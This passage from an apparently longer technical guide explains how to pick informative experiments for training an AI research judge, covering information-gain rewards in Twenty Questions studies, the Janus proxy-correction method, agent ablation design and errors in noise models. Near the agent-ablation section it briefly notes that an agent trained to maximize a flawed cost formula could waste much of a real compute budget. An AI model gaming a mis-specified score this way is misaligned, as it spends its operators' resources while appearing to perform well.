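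A result is also more useful if it bears on many later decisions. Suppose the judge's uncertainty about the effect of a kind of change has variance t², and the noise in each run has variance σ². One pair of runs reduces the judge's variance by t⁴ / (t² + 2σ²). If optimizer changes have a t of 10 thousandths and appear in 30% of future proposals, and σ is 8 thousandths, a pair of runs lowers the average squared error over all proposals by 13 squared thousandths. For a rarer change with a t of 15 thousandths that appears in 1% of proposals, a pair lowers the average error by only 1.4, although the judge knows less about that change.

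This may mean running an experiment that the team expects to fail. If the judge's training data includes only successful optimizer changes, a likely failure could teach it where such changes stop helping. But pairs chosen for difficulty aren't representative of the ideas the judge will evaluate, so the team should test the judge on a separate random sample.

### Training models to ask informative questions

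Two groups have used information gain as a reward for language models. Hartmann and colleagues trained models on Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. Each question is an experiment, and the possible objects are the hypotheses. The model lists objects that fit the answers so far and estimates the answer to the next question for each object. From these estimates, the researchers calculate the question's information gain and use it as part of the GRPO reward.

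They also rewarded correct guesses, because information gain doesn't reflect whether the player eventually wins. Before training, the model rarely guessed a specific object, so they first trained it on the game's outcome alone. The method more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion weights. A model with 14 billion weights improved by only 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants. In two of four settings, the trained models beat a method that calculates information gain during the game, at less than 1/25 of its running cost.

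Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, changed the source of the probabilities to a separate, larger language model, which estimates the answer to each question for each object. The model in training is therefore not graded against its own estimates, and the list of hypotheses can include objects it would not have generated. Questions that have no clear answer even when the object is known, such as whether it is cute, receive a low reward.

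Kriz and colleagues found that training on a question's expected information gain worked better than training on the gain from the answer it actually received. The two have the same average if the model of the answers is right, but the second also varies with which answer comes up. In the earlier example, where the experiment is right 80% of the time, the expected gain is 0.236 bits, while the gain from a single result ranges from −1.63 to +1.07 bits. They also rewarded questions for what later questions revealed, which helped when a good first question gave little information by itself.

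This reward is attractive for training research judgment because it needs only a model of how an experiment might turn out, without running the experiment on GPUs. But the results come from a game in which there is no penalty for asking questions and the answers are mostly reliable. In both projects, the skill transferred to a medical-interview benchmark, though that task is still very different from choosing training runs.

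### Spending expensive runs on a better proxy

An expensive result can improve later choices if the team also uses it to correct its cheap test. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict the brightness of a fluorescent protein and searched for variants with high predictions. Without this correction, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6 as the search moved away from the training data, while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

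In Janus, a language model writes both the candidate designs and the programs that predict how good they are. Janus uses the results of real evaluations to fit the programs' parameters and to decide which programs to keep. It chooses the next design to evaluate by scoring each candidate on a weighted sum of its predicted quality, the uncertainty of that prediction and its distance from earlier designs. The first two terms count for less if the design will probably be invalid. Janus also evaluates some designs without ranking them, in case all the prediction programs are wrong in the same way. A design can replace the current best only on the basis of a real evaluation.

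Liu and colleagues tested Janus on five engineering simulations. They counted how many real evaluations it needed to reach 99% of the improvement achieved by a similar search without prediction programs.

| Task | Search without predictions | Janus | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Network traffic | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Optical device | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
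| Perishable inventory | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average saving is 59%, but the two largest savings come from the tasks that needed the fewest evaluations, and the saving in total evaluations is 55%. Each method had only three seeds per task. Without updates to the prediction programs, the final improvement was 13% smaller on the network task and 34% smaller on the optical one. Choosing the programs by their rank correlation over all designs, instead of mainly by how well they picked out the best few, made the final improvement 3% and 38% smaller on the same two tasks. None of the tasks involved training a neural network, where random seeds would make each real evaluation less informative.

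### Getting agents to specify the whole experiment

An instruction to "run an ablation" leaves someone else to decide which components to remove and how many seeds to use. Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, measured how much this matters in 30 simulated research problems. An agent had to find out which of six components explained an improvement. The cost of an experiment was

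> cost = 1 + 0.6 × components tested + 0.35 × seeds

and the score was its information gain per unit of cost, as a percentage of the best value the budget allowed. When agents named only an action, the average score was 13.4%. When they had to list the components and the number of seeds, it rose to 75.6% for DeepSeek models and 57.2% for Qwen models.

The low starting score is weak evidence about the agents, because a fixed rule filled in the missing details and gave every model the same result. A better rule would have narrowed the gap. The cost formula is also unrealistic, and Arxidin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure GPU time. Testing six components and the unchanged model with nine seeds each takes 63 runs, compared with 18 for testing one component. Real compute would rise 3.5 times, but the formula's output rises only from 4.75 to 7.75. The formula therefore understates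 the compute that broad experiments need, and an agent that learned to maximize this score could waste much of a real compute budget.

### When the noise model is wrong

All these calculations depend on a model of the noise, and a team may not have a good one. For some decisions, a wrong estimate of the noise does little harm. A team that believes the noise is 1 when it is really 3 will run 32 ideas twice instead of 16 ideas four times, which lowers its expected gain by only 10%. The opposite mistake lowers it by 7%. Using five of the 64 runs to measure the noise first would lower it by about 2%, so even a rough measurement is probably worthwhile.

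A wrong noise estimate does more harm when the system chooses its own training experiments. If the team assumes a flip rate of 5% for every pair, it will expect 0.71 bits from a near tie that really offers 0.01. The judge will still be unsure after the result, so the system will choose similar pairs again. It can also keep choosing ideas that make training unstable, because their unpredictable results look like something the judge has yet to learn. Repeating one of these experiments exposes the mistake, because a gap in the judge's knowledge can't explain why the repeated runs give different results.

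Repeating small runs can't expose the proxy's scale error, and a model of the experiment that omits this error will overstate how much those runs reveal about the target scale. Information gain measures only how well an experiment separates the listed hypotheses, so it can be high even if all of them are wrong. Murphy's system therefore checks how well its best model predicts new results and prompts a language model for new hypotheses when the errors are too large. It works with scientific simulators and budgets of 6 to 25 experiments.

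A team training a research judge could make a similar check by choosing some experiments at random, including a few large ones, and predicting a range for each result. If the ranges are meant to contain the result 95% of the time, about 2 of 40 results should fall outside them. If 10 do, the team should correct its noise model before using it to choose more experiments.
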